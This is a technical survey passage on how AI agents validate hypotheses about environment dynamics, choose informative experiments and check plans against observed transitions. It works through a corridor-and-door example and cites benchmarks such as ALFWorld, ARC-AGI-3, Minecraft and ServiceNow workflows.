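- **Supported:** the condition held, the agent took the action, and the predicted effect followed.
- **Counterexampled:** the condition held and the agent took the action, but the effect did not follow.
- **Inconclusive:** the agent did not witness the condition, or the outcome was missing or ambiguous. This counts neither for nor against.

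Software errors, such as a command the interface could not parse, don't count. Only the observation itself counts, not the agent's summary of what happened.

A hypothesis becomes a validated rule when its supports S are varied enough:

Commit(H) ⇔ N_ep(S) ≥ τ_ep and N_bind(S) ≥ τ_bind and N_test(S) ≥ τ_test

The three counts are of distinct episodes, distinct *bindings* and independent tests. A binding is the particular object that fills a general role in the claim, such as the mug in "cooling an object in the fridge makes it cool". Under the thresholds in the appendix, a rule needs supports from at least two bindings in at least two episodes, and at least one support must be independent of any decision the hypothesis influenced. Wang and colleagues fixed these numbers before running the benchmarks.

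The observation that first suggested a hypothesis cannot validate it alone, but it seems to count as one of the two observations required. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the agent formed its cooling rule from bread in episode 74, found support for it with lettuce in episode 76, and used it on a mug in episode 79. Without the rule, the agent tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and never recovered from the failure.

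Repeating a test in the same setting adds little to a hypothesis's validation. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the agent collected more than 4,500 supporting records for 236 hypotheses, but only 36 became validated rules. Several measurements from one experimental design count as a single test, so a long experiment cannot validate a rule by itself.

Some tasks consist of one long episode, so the agent cannot use two. It must instead pass one test on a new case, with its prediction fixed in advance. In one task, it had to find the frequency that activates a reactor. It fitted the law f = 99.01d + 102.24, where d is the density of a crystal, and predicted 6,172.69 Hz for a crystal it had not yet tried. The reactor activated at 6,173 Hz. The frequency had to be within 2 Hz of the correct value, and frequencies in these tasks ran to several thousand hertz, so a wrong law was unlikely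 to pass by luck.

### Hypothesis A under this standard

Hypothesis A is that PRESS opens the door from anywhere. Its general role is the cell from which the agent presses. Its only support so far is the press from cell 2 in step 2, which also suggested the hypothesis. That is one binding in one episode, so the hypothesis may not yet guide a plan.

Suppose a new episode begins with the agent back in cell 1 and the door closed. The next press could change A's status in several ways:

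| What happens in the new episode | Outcome for A | Status of A |
|---|---|---|
| PRESS from cell 3, and the door opens | Supported | Validated: two cells, two episodes |
| PRESS from cell 2, and the door opens | Supported | Not validated for other cells, because the cell has not varied |
| PRESS from cell 3, and the door stays closed | Counterexampled | Narrowed to cell 2, and not validated |
| PRESS from cell 3, but the harness loses the command | Not counted | Unchanged |

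The first row would also refute C, which says that only cell 2 works. But it would not distinguish A from B, the hypothesis that PRESS toggles the door, because both predict that a closed door will open. Only a press with the door already open could distinguish them. EvoBelief limits a rule to the conditions covered by its evidence, in this case closed doors. The limited rule is enough for a plan that presses once and walks through.

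Observing a rule hold in two cells doesn't prove that it holds in all of them. The thresholds are a convention for when to risk relying on a rule, and the agent must be able to withdraw a rule that later fails.

### How a rule loses its authority

When EvoBelief encounters a counterexample to a rule, it first narrows the rule to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports, then applies the commitment test again. A rule that no longer passes is *demoted*, which means it loses its authority but keeps its evidence, so new support can restore it. The agent *retires* a rule, and stops using it, only when repeated counterexamples have left it with no supporting evidence.

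Wang and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent must open a locked door to reach a box. The red key matches the door but never works. The blue key works for 20 episodes, and then the green key works instead, without announcement. In one run, an experiment in episode 5 validated the rule that the blue key opens the door. This rule didn't account for whether the door was locked, and the agent dropped it within three decisions. The agent validated a more careful version in episode 6 and used it in every plan until the switch. That version failed in episodes 21 and 22, and the agent then discarded the evidence from before the switch. In episode 26, a new experiment validated the rule for the green key.

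A success that the agent obtained by using a rule is not independent support for that rule, because the rule determined where the agent tested it. For example, an agent that trusts hypothesis C walks to cell 2 in every episode, presses, and sees the door open. After ten episodes it has ten successes, but it has never pressed from another cell, so it has never tested the word "only" in C. If A is true, the agent can follow C forever without seeing it fail. A failure would still count as evidence, since a door that stayed closed after a press from cell 2 would be a counterexample.

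It can also be hard to tell whether an apparent counterexample is genuine. In another of the tasks, the agent has to work out which soil nutrients make a seed grow. In a pilot, it discarded a correct rule because nothing had grown in a plot with the right nutrients. The plot may have had no seed, but the agent couldn't see this because the game doesn't show seeds in the soil. The revised agent accepts "nothing grew" as a counterexample only after it has planted a seed and waited long enough. In 24 later tasks, it deferred 35 observations that the first version would have counted against a rule.

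The evidence that these thresholds improve results is weak. In the grid world, the researchers tested a version that could act on a rule after one supporting observation. It succeeded in 68.3% of 240 episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full method, and they report this as a null result. The grid world is deterministic, so an effect that occurs once will occur again under the same conditions, and a second observation adds less than it would in a noisy environment. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisy environments would need statistical tests instead of counts.

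### Weaker substitutes, ranked

Testing a hypothesis against transitions requires records and sometimes extra actions, so many systems use less demanding checks. The table ranks these alternatives from weakest to strongest by what passing each one establishes. The last column shows whether each would reject D, the false hypothesis that RIGHT opens the door.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Would it reject D? |
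|---|---|---|
| The model reviews its own answer | The model still accepts the answer on a second look | Only if the model comes to doubt D |
| Several of the model's predictions agree | The model's belief is stable | Not if the model believes D every time |
| The program respects declared invariants | The program runs and broke no stated rule when tested | No |
| A single action succeeds | The intended effect occurred | Yes, once RIGHT has failed to open the door |
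| The prediction matches a transition | The observed result was the predicted one | Yes, at step 1 |

### The model's review of its own answer

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model critiques and revises its answer without outside information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates this from revision with external feedback, because gains from feedback don't show that a model can find its own mistakes. In an early study, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models failed to correct their reasoning without feedback. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites this work as a starting point.

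More recent results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Averaged over several models, accuracy rose by 5.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 1.1 points on a test of common sense, and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA questions normally have four options, so the starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing, and some of the gain may have come from repairing badly formed answers. Developers have also begun to train models to correct themselves, for example with SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning.

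*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small models on an easier version of the task, in which they received the correct answer and had to find the flaw in their own reasoning. The paper argues that a model that fails this version is unlikely to succeed without the answer. It also found that, beyond some point, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy.

A model needs something to check its plan against. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) asks a model to check its own plan for stacking blocks, and its planning prompts include a formal definition of the domain. One rule, for example, is that the hand must be empty before it can pick up a block. With correct rules, the model can go through the plan step by step and find a violation. In an unfamiliar environment, however, the agent is unsure of the rules. If it believes D and D is false, even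 a careful check against D can miss the plan's errors.

### Agreement among the model's own predictions

A harness can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers disagree, instead of asking it for a verdict. Two papers on recovering computer networks after a cyberattack do this and explicitly define a hallucinated action.

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that leaves the expected time to recovery unchanged. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) widens the definition to include actions that make recovery take longer, such as shutting down a component unrelated to the attack, because someone has to undo the disruption. Since the definition is based on progress rather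 than false beliefs, it also covers some actions whose effects the agent predicted correctly. In the corridor, stepping LEFT on the way to the goal would be a hallucinated action even if the agent knew where it would end up.

The 2025 method has a language model propose three actions, simulate the recovery that would follow each one, and choose the action with the shortest simulated recovery. Hammar and colleagues prove that this avoids hallucinated actions if at least one of the candidates is sound and

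δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that a sound action brings, and J and J̃ are the longest true and predicted recovery times. The error η is the largest total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 2. If both recovery times are at most 10 steps and a sound action saves at least one, η must be below 1/220, or about 0.0045. The guarantee therefore requires a model that already predicts the environment almost perfectly. Hammar and colleagues suggest estimating η by comparing predictions with records of past incidents, which amounts to a replay check.

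Still, removing the filter raised the share of ineffective actions from 8.4% to 15.9% and failed recoveries from 3.0% to 7.8%. But the researchers had fine-tuned the model on 68,000 incidents, including examples of how to judge the state of a recovery, and an agent in a new environment has no such training.

The 2026 method measures agreement directly. For N candidate actions with predicted remaining times T₁ to T_N and mean T̄, the consistency is

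λ = exp(−(β/N) Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Hammar and colleagues used three candidates, set β to 0.9, and had the system abstain when λ was 0.9 or lower. If the predictions are 5, 5 and 5 steps, λ is 1 and the system acts, but if they are 5, 5 and 6, λ is about 0.82 and it abstains. With whole-number predictions, the system therefore acts only when all three are identical. After abstaining, it gets outside feedback, for instance by trying the action in a replica of the network, and generates new candidates.

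Without abstention, the probability of a hallucinated action rose from 0.02 to 0.06. Some of the benefit of abstaining presumably comes from the outside feedback, which the system requests only when it abstains. The method also guarantees that no more than a chosen share of hallucinated actions will pass. To set the threshold, however, the researchers had to identify 100 hallucinated actions by hand, and the guarantee holds for new cases that resemble those examples.

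One can also measure agreement between programs. Schwoebel and colleagues compared 30 programs that language models had written for simulated worlds, and a vote among the programs identified every wrong prediction without a false alarm. They warn that the vote would fail if all the programs shared a mistake, such as misreading an ambiguous rule in the same way. D could be such a mistake if the model has learned from thousands of games in which walking into a door opens it.

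### Declared invariants

An *invariant* is a statement that must be true in every state. For the corridor, a person might declare that the agent is always in one of cells 1 to 6, that the door is either open or closed, and that the agent never enters cell 4 while the door is closed. Unlike the previous two checks, an invariant check can reject a program for a definite reason that doesn't depend on the model's evaluation.

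Schwoebel and colleagues use invariants in OpenWorld, a framework in which a language model writes a simulator from a description of the rules. OpenWorld accepts a program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test inputs without breaking an invariant. A second language model can also review the program. Each of these checks raised accuracy on test transitions by 0.24 compared with accepting programs unchecked.

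The researchers also report that the gates did not help with a weak generator, a model of 3 billion parameters. The gates accepted every program it wrote, although none was correct on every branch of the rules. The researchers state that "verified" in their title means consistent with the invariants, and a program can be consistent with them without being true to the environment. In the corridor, D breaks none of the three invariants, and neither does a program in which PRESS does nothing.

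Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, found a similar gap with stronger models. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, wrote formal models of nine simple games from descriptions. Of 135 results, 134 passed a strict audit of whether the formal model ran and was internally consistent, but only 28 of those matched the reference version of the game exactly. Some of the others may be acceptable, since the comparison also penalises a formal model for dividing the game into more or fewer states than the reference. But passing the audit was clearly weak evidence that a formal model described the right game.

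### Success or failure of a single action

An environment that reports only whether an action worked is a borderline case, because the report looks like a reward but can also be the effect that a hypothesis predicted. If an agent believes that smelting iron ore yields an iron ingot, then whether it has an ingot afterwards is an observation that tests this belief. This counts as validation under EvoBelief's standard, though a failure gives very little information about its cause.

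*Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces XENON, an agent built around this kind of feedback. To obtain an item in Minecraft, a player needs the right ingredients and the right action, which in this set-up is mining, crafting or smelting. A language model first guesses the ingredients for every item. XENON then tries to obtain items and learns only whether each attempt succeeded, but after a success it can also see which ingredients the game consumed, and it replaces the guess with that list.

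A failure could mean that the action was wrong, that the ingredients were wrong, or that the software controlling the character performed the action badly. XENON separates these by counting, and rules out an action for an item once its failures outnumber its successes by two. When it has ruled out all three actions, which takes at least six failures for an item it has never obtained, it treats the ingredients as wrong. It then replaces them with the ingredients of similarly named items it has already obtained. After more than three of these revisions, it marks the item as one that may not exist and removes it from the requirements of other items.

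Lee and colleagues measured the share of 67 items for which the agent had learned exactly the right ingredients. After 400 episodes, XENON reached about 0.6 in one version of Minecraft and 0.9 in another with a more capable controller. An agent that showed the language model the record of failures and asked it to correct its own beliefs stayed at about 0.4 in both, no better than an agent that never corrected its beliefs.

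In a text version with a perfect controller, the researchers also altered the game's rules so that they conflicted with what the model had learned about Minecraft:

| Who corrects actions / ingredients | Original rules | Altered ingredients | Altered actions | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON / XENON | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Language model / XENON | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Nobody / XENON | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
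| XENON / language model | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| XENON / nobody | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The language model's corrections to actions helped a little under the original rules, but not at all once the actions had changed. Its corrections to ingredients helped when the ingredients had changed, but still left it far behind XENON. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is small and old, and a current one would probably make better use of the failures. Still, the comparison shows that a model can fail to act on evidence in its prompt, which is a reason to have the harness do the counting.

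### Winning with the wrong theory

An agent with access to a reward still needs to check its hypotheses against observed transitions, because it can win with a false theory. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 while believing something false about clicks, and the nutrient tasks show the same problem on a larger scale. On the harder version, two of the agents that Wang and colleagues used for comparison each completed 9 of 12 tasks but scored zero on questions about the hidden rule for what makes the plant grow. The scores come from a language model acting as judge, which may have missed knowledge that an agent had but did not state clearly.

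The reverse also happened. In the six-task pilot, EvoBelief's agent completed no tasks, even though it had found the hidden nutrient rule in every task of the easier version. It adjusted the soil correctly but then left the planting to a component that did not use the rule. Reward alone would have ranked it below agents that had not found the rule.

A reward depends on the theory, the plan, the execution and luck all at once, whereas a transition concerns one action and its effect.

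### Dynamics and goals

Observed transitions can validate hypotheses about the dynamics, meaning what actions do, but not about the goal. Suppose the corridor agent wrongly believes that its goal is to stand in the doorway at cell 4. A replay check would find no error if the agent predicted every move correctly, walked to cell 4 and stopped there, two cells short of the actual goal.

In OpenWorld, a person declares the objectives and how much each one matters, and the acceptance gates test only the program that predicts transitions. EvoBelief also leaves the goal out of its hypotheses, so evidence from one task carries over to others. For example, a rule about cooling objects in the fridge is true whether the agent wants a cool mug or a cool lettuce.

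An agent can test a belief about its goal if the environment signals when the task is complete. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, the agent can see when it has moved on to the next level, so it can test "the level ends when the picture matches the target" like any other hypothesis about an observable effect. Each step that doesn't end the level rules out some possible goals. If the corridor task ends as soon as the agent reaches its goal, the three recorded steps show that the goal is not simply to open the door or to reach cell 2 or 3. But evidence that confirms a goal is scarce, because each level ends only once.

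Many environments give no such signal. An agent shopping on a website may know which click will place the order, and the site will confirm that the order went through. But that transition doesn't show whether the customer wanted this size or the next one up, so the agent has to ask the customer.

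## Choosing actions that test a hypothesis

Hypotheses A (PRESS opens the door from anywhere), B (PRESS toggles the door) and C (PRESS opens the door only from cell 2) all fit the corridor log, because their predictions differ only for presses that the log doesn't contain.

Logs often have gaps like this because agents collect them while working on a task, so some conditions never vary and others always vary together. In the heating example from Wang and colleagues, the compound might have decomposed because of the temperature, the length of heating or the vessel. One batch isn't enough to tell which, so someone has to heat another and change only one of the three.

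The agent has to act to get the missing observation, so "checking before acting" can only mean checking before committing to a plan that depends on the hypothesis. Simulating the action in the agent's own world model can't supply that observation, because if the model is a program written from hypothesis A, a simulated button press will do what A predicts, whatever the real button does.

### How much one press can settle

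Suppose A, B and C are equally likely. The agent's uncertainty is then log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If each hypothesis predicts a definite outcome, the information the agent can expect from an action a is

I(a) = −Σ P(o | a) log₂ P(o | a)

where P(o | a) is the combined probability of the hypotheses that predict outcome o. If they all predict the same outcome, I(a) is zero.

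| Test | A predicts | B predicts | C predicts | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGHT at (cell 3, open) | cell 4, open | cell 4, open | cell 4, open | 0 |
| PRESS at (cell 2, closed) | open | open | open | 0 |
| PRESS at (cell 3, open) | open | closed | open | 0.918 |
| PRESS at (cell 1, closed) | open | open | closed | 0.918 |

The agent is in cell 3 with the door open, so it can run the third test immediately. The door has a one-in-three chance of closing, which would leave only B. Otherwise A and C remain, with one bit of uncertainty between them. The expected gain is therefore 1.585 − ⅔ × 1 = 0.918 bits.

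If the door stays open, no further press in this episode can separate A from C, because the agent has no way to close the door under either hypothesis. To tell them apart, it has to reset the corridor and press in cell 1 while the door is closed. Counting the reset as one action, the agent needs one action if B is true and three otherwise, an average of 2.33. It could also reset first and do all its pressing in cell 1, which takes 2.67 actions on average. The first press is equally informative in both procedures, but the second procedure always requires a reset.

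The formula needs a probability for every hypothesis, and an agent may have no good way to estimate one. The scientific discovery agent in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) instead looks for experiments on which its hypotheses predict different results. A small language model generates a batch of hypotheses, and a larger one turns them into a main hypothesis and several alternatives. *EvoSCM* (2026) also chooses experiments on which the surviving hypotheses' predictions differ, and it records each prediction before the experiment so that the language model can't simply explain any result afterwards. Performance fell noticeably when the researchers removed this requirement.

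Choosing tests for which rival hypotheses predict different results seems to matter most late in an investigation. In simulations of rule discovery, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) found that an agent could eliminate many implausible models just by seeking information about a model's parameters. But two hypotheses were still tied after 32 trials unless the agent also sought evidence about which model was right.

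### Tests that can only agree

If an agent tests its preferred hypothesis, C, by pressing in cell 2 with the door closed, it gains zero bits of information, because A and B also predict that the door will open.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) looked for confirming tests like this in eleven language models (three were counted twice, with and without extended reasoning). It adapted an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason ran on 29 people in 1960. Wason told them that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them ask about other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and asks about 8-10-12 gets a yes, which fits both the suspected rule and the true one. Asking about 1-2-3 would expose the mistake, because it also gets a yes but doesn't fit the suspected rule.

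The language models, all of which are now old, mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. The six that reasoned at length before answering found the rule in 42% of episodes on average. Either of two prompts raised this to 56%. The first told them to try the opposite of their last triple in some respect, and the second told them to look for two complementary rules at once. The five models that answered directly started at 19%, which the first prompt raised to 25% and the second lowered to 13%. Confirming tests can't fully explain the failures, because the three models tested with and without reasoning found more rules when they reasoned, even though their tests became more confirming.

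A test can be useful even when the agent expects it to succeed. If the agent favours A and presses in cell 1, it expects the door to open, but the door will stay closed if C is true. The test can distinguish the two hypotheses because C is narrower than A. Before running a test, it therefore helps to check whether any hypothesis not yet ruled out predicts a different result.

The same problem can arise when an agent consults a simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models the option of using a simulator. In four kinds of interactive task, including Sokoban and robot manipulation, the simulator was a clone of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Even so, six models succeeded less often with access than without it, two slightly more often, and one equally often. The changes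 in average success ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 2. Use of the simulator ranged from 7% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to more than 99% for Llama 4 Maverick, with GPT-5 at 21%. When the researchers required the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task. Success also tended to be lower when models called the simulator more often, although difficult cases could have caused both.

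For questions about pictures, the simulator was a video generator that the model prompted with text. Qian and colleagues found that it helped mostly when the model used the simulator to check a guess it had already made. But if the guess was wrong, the simulator could produce a plausible scene that matched it, which reinforced the model's mistake. Video generators are especially prone to this because the wording of the prompt shapes what they draw. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several hypotheses and keeping the one whose predictions best match what the agent has observed, but they did not test this.

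Acting in the real environment does not always expose a wrong hypothesis. Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Workspace Optimization* that when a model mistakes an ARC-AGI-3 game for one it knows, it chooses actions based on that mistake, and the results can seem to support it.

### Testing without a list of rivals

Early in a game, an agent may not have a useful list of hypotheses to compare. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, describe an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that chooses experiments partly from counts of what it has seen. It groups observed effects by the type of object, the action and the object's surroundings. Suppose group j has n observations, and effect e occurred in C(e) of them. The agent estimates the probability of that effect as

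q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n)

where m is the number of different effects seen so far in the game, or 2 if there have been fewer. The added 1 keeps a group uncertain when it has few observations. The group's uncertainty η is the entropy of these probabilities divided by log m, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The average of η over all groups, weighted by their numbers of observations, is called the *ontology error*.

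The games are deterministic, so if one action has different effects on the same type of object, the agent's description of the situation is probably incomplete. In an example from the paper, a player tries to move right ten times, but moves only six times and stays put the other four. With two possible effects, η is 0.98. If the agent splits the attempts by whether a wall is in the way, each group has only one effect, and the average η falls to 0.59. The remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of observations. A misread screen or a hidden variable can also produce mixed effects, so the agent can't determine the cause from a high η alone.

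A related score guides what the agent tries next. For a type of object and an action tried n times, with the most common effect occurring s times, the score averages 1 − (1 + s)/(2 + n). In the corridor this gives ½ for LEFT, which the agent has never tried, ⅓ for PRESS and ¼ for RIGHT. The agent would therefore tend to try LEFT first, although A, B and C agree about what LEFT does. If the list of hypotheses is complete, that move would be wasted. But if LEFT closes the door, the agent could discover this by trying it, whereas comparing A, B and C would never suggest the test.

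With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent solved 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4%. Without the uncertainty measure, it solved 12 and scored 58.2%. With GPT-5.5, the full agent solved 21. Courtis and colleagues examined nine games in which the two Opus versions completed different numbers of levels. The full version observed 920 distinct effects, and the reduced version observed 449. Both modelled nearly all the effects they observed, so the reduced version did worse mainly because it had less evidence. In one game, g50t, it repeated similar sequences of actions and completed no levels, while the full version completed all seven.

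Some of the 20-point difference may arise because the uncertainty measure also influences how the language model writes its program. In a separate test on g50t, the measure improved predictions even when every version received the same transitions. Exploration also sometimes went to details that had nothing to do with winning, though Courtis and colleagues note that it is often impossible to know in advance which details are irrelevant.

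### Hidden side effects in office software

Business software can change records that the agent isn't looking at, whereas in a game the agent can usually see what its action changed. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses World of Workflows, a benchmark set in the business platform ServiceNow. For example, when an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee, the software may also change the equipment's priority but report only that the assignment succeeded. If the agent later transfers the equipment, it may unknowingly break a company policy.

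The method, WorldAbduct, learns such rules from a set of training tasks. One language-model agent reads the record of an attempt and looks for signs of a hidden effect, such as a flag that was false earlier and is true later. It then proposes which action might have caused the change. A second agent tests the proposal in a fresh copy of the environment, taking up to 50 actions and choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. It can accept the rule, revise it, or leave it unresolved. Only accepted rules go into the list that the working agent consults.

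In one case, incomplete feedback suggested that the software raised an asset's cost above a threshold of $10,000. The agent tried values below the threshold, and the results contradicted this rule. Testing only expensive assets might never have exposed the mistake. The agent concluded that the software transforms the cost when it creates the record. A separate test showed that the software keeps a correction entered afterwards.

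Across four language models, the method ran 64 such checks. It accepted 50 rules as first proposed and 8 after revision, and left 6 unresolved. A check took 13 to 19 interactions on average, depending on the model, while a complete task took roughly 20 steps. When Gao and colleagues compared the 54 stored rules with the benchmark's hidden workflows, 49 were fully correct and 5 were missing some of their conditions.

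The table shows the percentage of test tasks each system completed safely, meaning it broke no policy and either reached the requested result or correctly refused an impossible task. ReAct is a plain agent, and E-Ledger is the researchers' harness before it has learned anything. The systems in the other three columns start from E-Ledger and learn from the training tasks. MemoHarness revises the harness after diagnosing past attempts, and WorldEvolver records the changes visible in the software's responses, but neither runs targeted tests of hidden rules.

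| Language model | ReAct | E-Ledger | MemoHarness | WorldEvolver | WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35 | 35 | 50 | 45 | 65 |
| Kimi-K3 | 20 | 25 | 65 | 45 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35 | 30 | 65 | 45 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 50 | 75 | 60 | 80 |

WorldAbduct came first with every model, but there were only 20 test tasks, so its lead over MemoHarness was just one to three tasks. Comparing it with a version that stored hypotheses without checking them is a better way to measure the effect of checking. With GLM-5.3-Flash, both versions completed 80% of tasks, but the version without checks broke policies more often, and its safe completion rate was 65%, compared with 75% for the full method. Its untested rules were sometimes too broad or too narrow, which led to disallowed actions.

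During training, the method received reward feedback from the benchmark's evaluator, and all the learning systems could use the available tools to inspect hidden records. An agent with only the software's normal responses would find it harder to confirm hidden effects.

### When a test is worth its cost

The agent in cell 3 could run an informative test by pressing once, but it probably should not. The door is open, and all three hypotheses predict that three RIGHTs will reach the goal. Finishing now takes six actions in total, which matches the human baseline and scores 100%. Pressing first would reduce the score to 73%, or to 56% if B is true, since the agent would then have to press again to reopen the door.

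The answer matters more if the next level begins in cell 3 with the door closed. The agent could walk back to cell 2 and press there, which reaches the goal in six actions under all three hypotheses. If it presses in cell 3 instead, it needs four actions under A or B and seven under C, an average of five. Pressing in cell 3 is both an experiment and the first step of a plan. Courtis and colleagues call the general idea *goal-directed falsification*, in which a plan that should win either wins or produces a counterexample that bears on the goal.

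EvoBelief applies similar reasoning before it accepts an experiment. The experiment must have at least two plausible outcomes that would lead to different next actions, and it must address a question that no validated rule or available reading already answers. The agent must also be able to set up the experiment within its budget. It decides in advance which results would support or contradict the hypothesis, and it cancels a waiting experiment if other evidence answers the question first.

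How much experimenting this allows depends on the task. On the household tasks, EvoBelief ran no experiments because ordinary transitions supplied enough evidence. In the search for reactor frequencies, it could use up to 208 of its 320 actions for experiments. In the grid world with the changing keys, when the agent ran no experiments, the important rules never gained the independent support needed for validation, and the agent did no better than one with no learned rules.

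A fixed budget limits the harm from too much testing, but the agent still has to choose what to test. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied this choice in simulated environments where facts can change during a task. A probe uses one step and reveals the current value of one fact, such as whether a tool is available. It checks the agent's belief about the state, not a hypothesis about what an action does. Their method scores each fact by its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since the last check and the model's own uncertainty. The agent probes the highest-scoring fact if the score passes a threshold and budget remains.

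In the environment built around tools, 43% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31% when it probed at regular intervals. Leaving the model's uncertainty out of the score raised the share of correct beliefs to 49% but lowered task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. The experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small and outdated model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current agents.

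Song and Cai also derive a limit on task success. If the agent has H steps, uses P of them for probes, and needs K effective actions to finish, then

P(success) ≤ η(H − P)/K

where η is the greatest chance that any one task action is effective. For example, with 20 steps, ten effective actions needed and η at 0.6, eight probes limit the chance of success to 72%. Without probes, the formula imposes no limit below 100%. Probing can still pay for itself if better beliefs raise η enough.

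The model's uncertainty is a poor guide to errors in hypotheses it rates as very likely. Suppose the corridor agent gives A a probability of 98%, and B and C 1% each. The press in cell 3 is then expected to yield only 0.08 bits of information. If B is true, the agent will skip the test that would have corrected its error. This is a reason to test a hypothesis that the next plan depends on, even when the model gives it a high probability.

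These calculations assume that a bad result wastes only a few actions. If a second press jammed the door shut, testing B could make the goal unreachable. WorldAbduct avoids this problem by testing in a fresh copy of the environment. But the copy must contain the rules under test. For example, a trial installation of ServiceNow without the company's automatic workflows would not show their hidden side effects. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 has no parallel copies to practise on, so every action it uses for testing delays its progress. Sarafian and colleagues therefore have one part of their agent propose informative actions early in a game, before its world model is good enough for planning. Wang and colleagues suggest explicit risk limits or human approval for experiments that are costly or cannot be undone.

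## Checking a plan before and during execution

A plan can fail even when every rule behind it is true, because the agent may be wrong about its starting state or put the right actions in the wrong order. It can also succeed when a rule is false, as Opus 4.7's did on the first level of ka59. A replay check tests only the rules, so the plan needs its own test, partly before the agent acts and partly while it acts.

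### From simulation to the first mismatch

1. Simulate the whole plan in the world model, starting from the state the agent observes now.
2. Reject the plan if an action's precondition fails along the way, or if the simulation doesn't end at the goal.
3. Execute one action in the environment.
4. Compare the observed result with the result the simulation predicted for that action.
5. If they match, execute the next action. If they differ, stop, add the transition to the log as a counterexample, and make a new plan from the observed state.

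The first two steps require no environment actions, but they test the plan only against the agent's current hypothesis. Suppose the agent is using hypothesis A (PRESS opens the door from anywhere), but C is true (PRESS opens it only from cell 2). A new episode begins in cell 1 with the door closed, and the agent plans to PRESS and then go RIGHT five times. The simulation uses A, so it ends at the goal and the plan passes.

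| Action | A predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. PRESS | cell 1, open | cell 1, closed |
| 2. RIGHT | cell 2, open | cell 2, closed |
| 3. RIGHT | cell 3, open | cell 3, closed |
| 4. RIGHT | cell 4, open | cell 3, closed |

An agent that compares each result with its prediction stops after action 1. It can then walk to cell 2, press there and finish in a total of seven actions, which scores 73% against the human baseline of six actions. An agent that doesn't make this comparison notices the problem only when the door blocks it at action 4. It then has to walk back, finishing in ten actions and scoring 36%. It may also draw the wrong lesson, because the action that visibly failed was RIGHT but the mistake was about PRESS.

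As in a replay check, comparing only the agent's cell would not be enough, because actions 1 to 3 would all match.

In this case the agent could have avoided the mismatch. C was still consistent with its log, so the agent could have simulated the plan under C as well and found that the plan ends in cell 3. The plan RIGHT, PRESS and four more RIGHTs also takes six actions, and it reaches the goal under A, B and C. When two plans take the same number of actions, an agent can choose the one that works under more of the remaining hypotheses.

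### A plan executor that the agent could bypass

Rodionov's May 2026 agent for ARC-AGI-3 checks its plans as it carries them out, using a program called the *plan executor*. The agent gives the executor a sequence of actions, and the executor simulates them in the world model and carries them out in the game. After each action, it compares the predicted frame with the game's frame once the screen stops changing. If the two differ, the executor stops and saves the details for the agent to inspect. It also stops when the level ends.

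The prompt told the agent to use the executor as early as possible and to treat any mismatch as a modelling error to fix before going on. However, the agent could bypass this check by sending actions straight to the game.

In the simpler July version, the executor was still in the agent's folder, but none of the prompts mentioned it. Rodionov notes that the agent was therefore not instructed to check plans during play. The study provides little evidence on whether stopping at a mismatch helps, because it neither required the agent to use the executor nor compared runs with and without it.

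The check can also stop a good plan because the model predicted a decoration's appearance incorrectly. In ARC-AGI-3, such a stop uses only extra computation, but pausing could do more harm in an environment that keeps changing while the agent thinks.

### How errors add up in a long simulation

If each simulated step has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a 20-step rollout has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of being entirely correct. This is equivalent to the 64% chance of at least one error given by Song and Cai's formula. The chance of a fully correct rollout drops below one half at 14 steps. For a 90% chance of getting all 20 steps right, the world model would need an error rate of about 0.5% per step.

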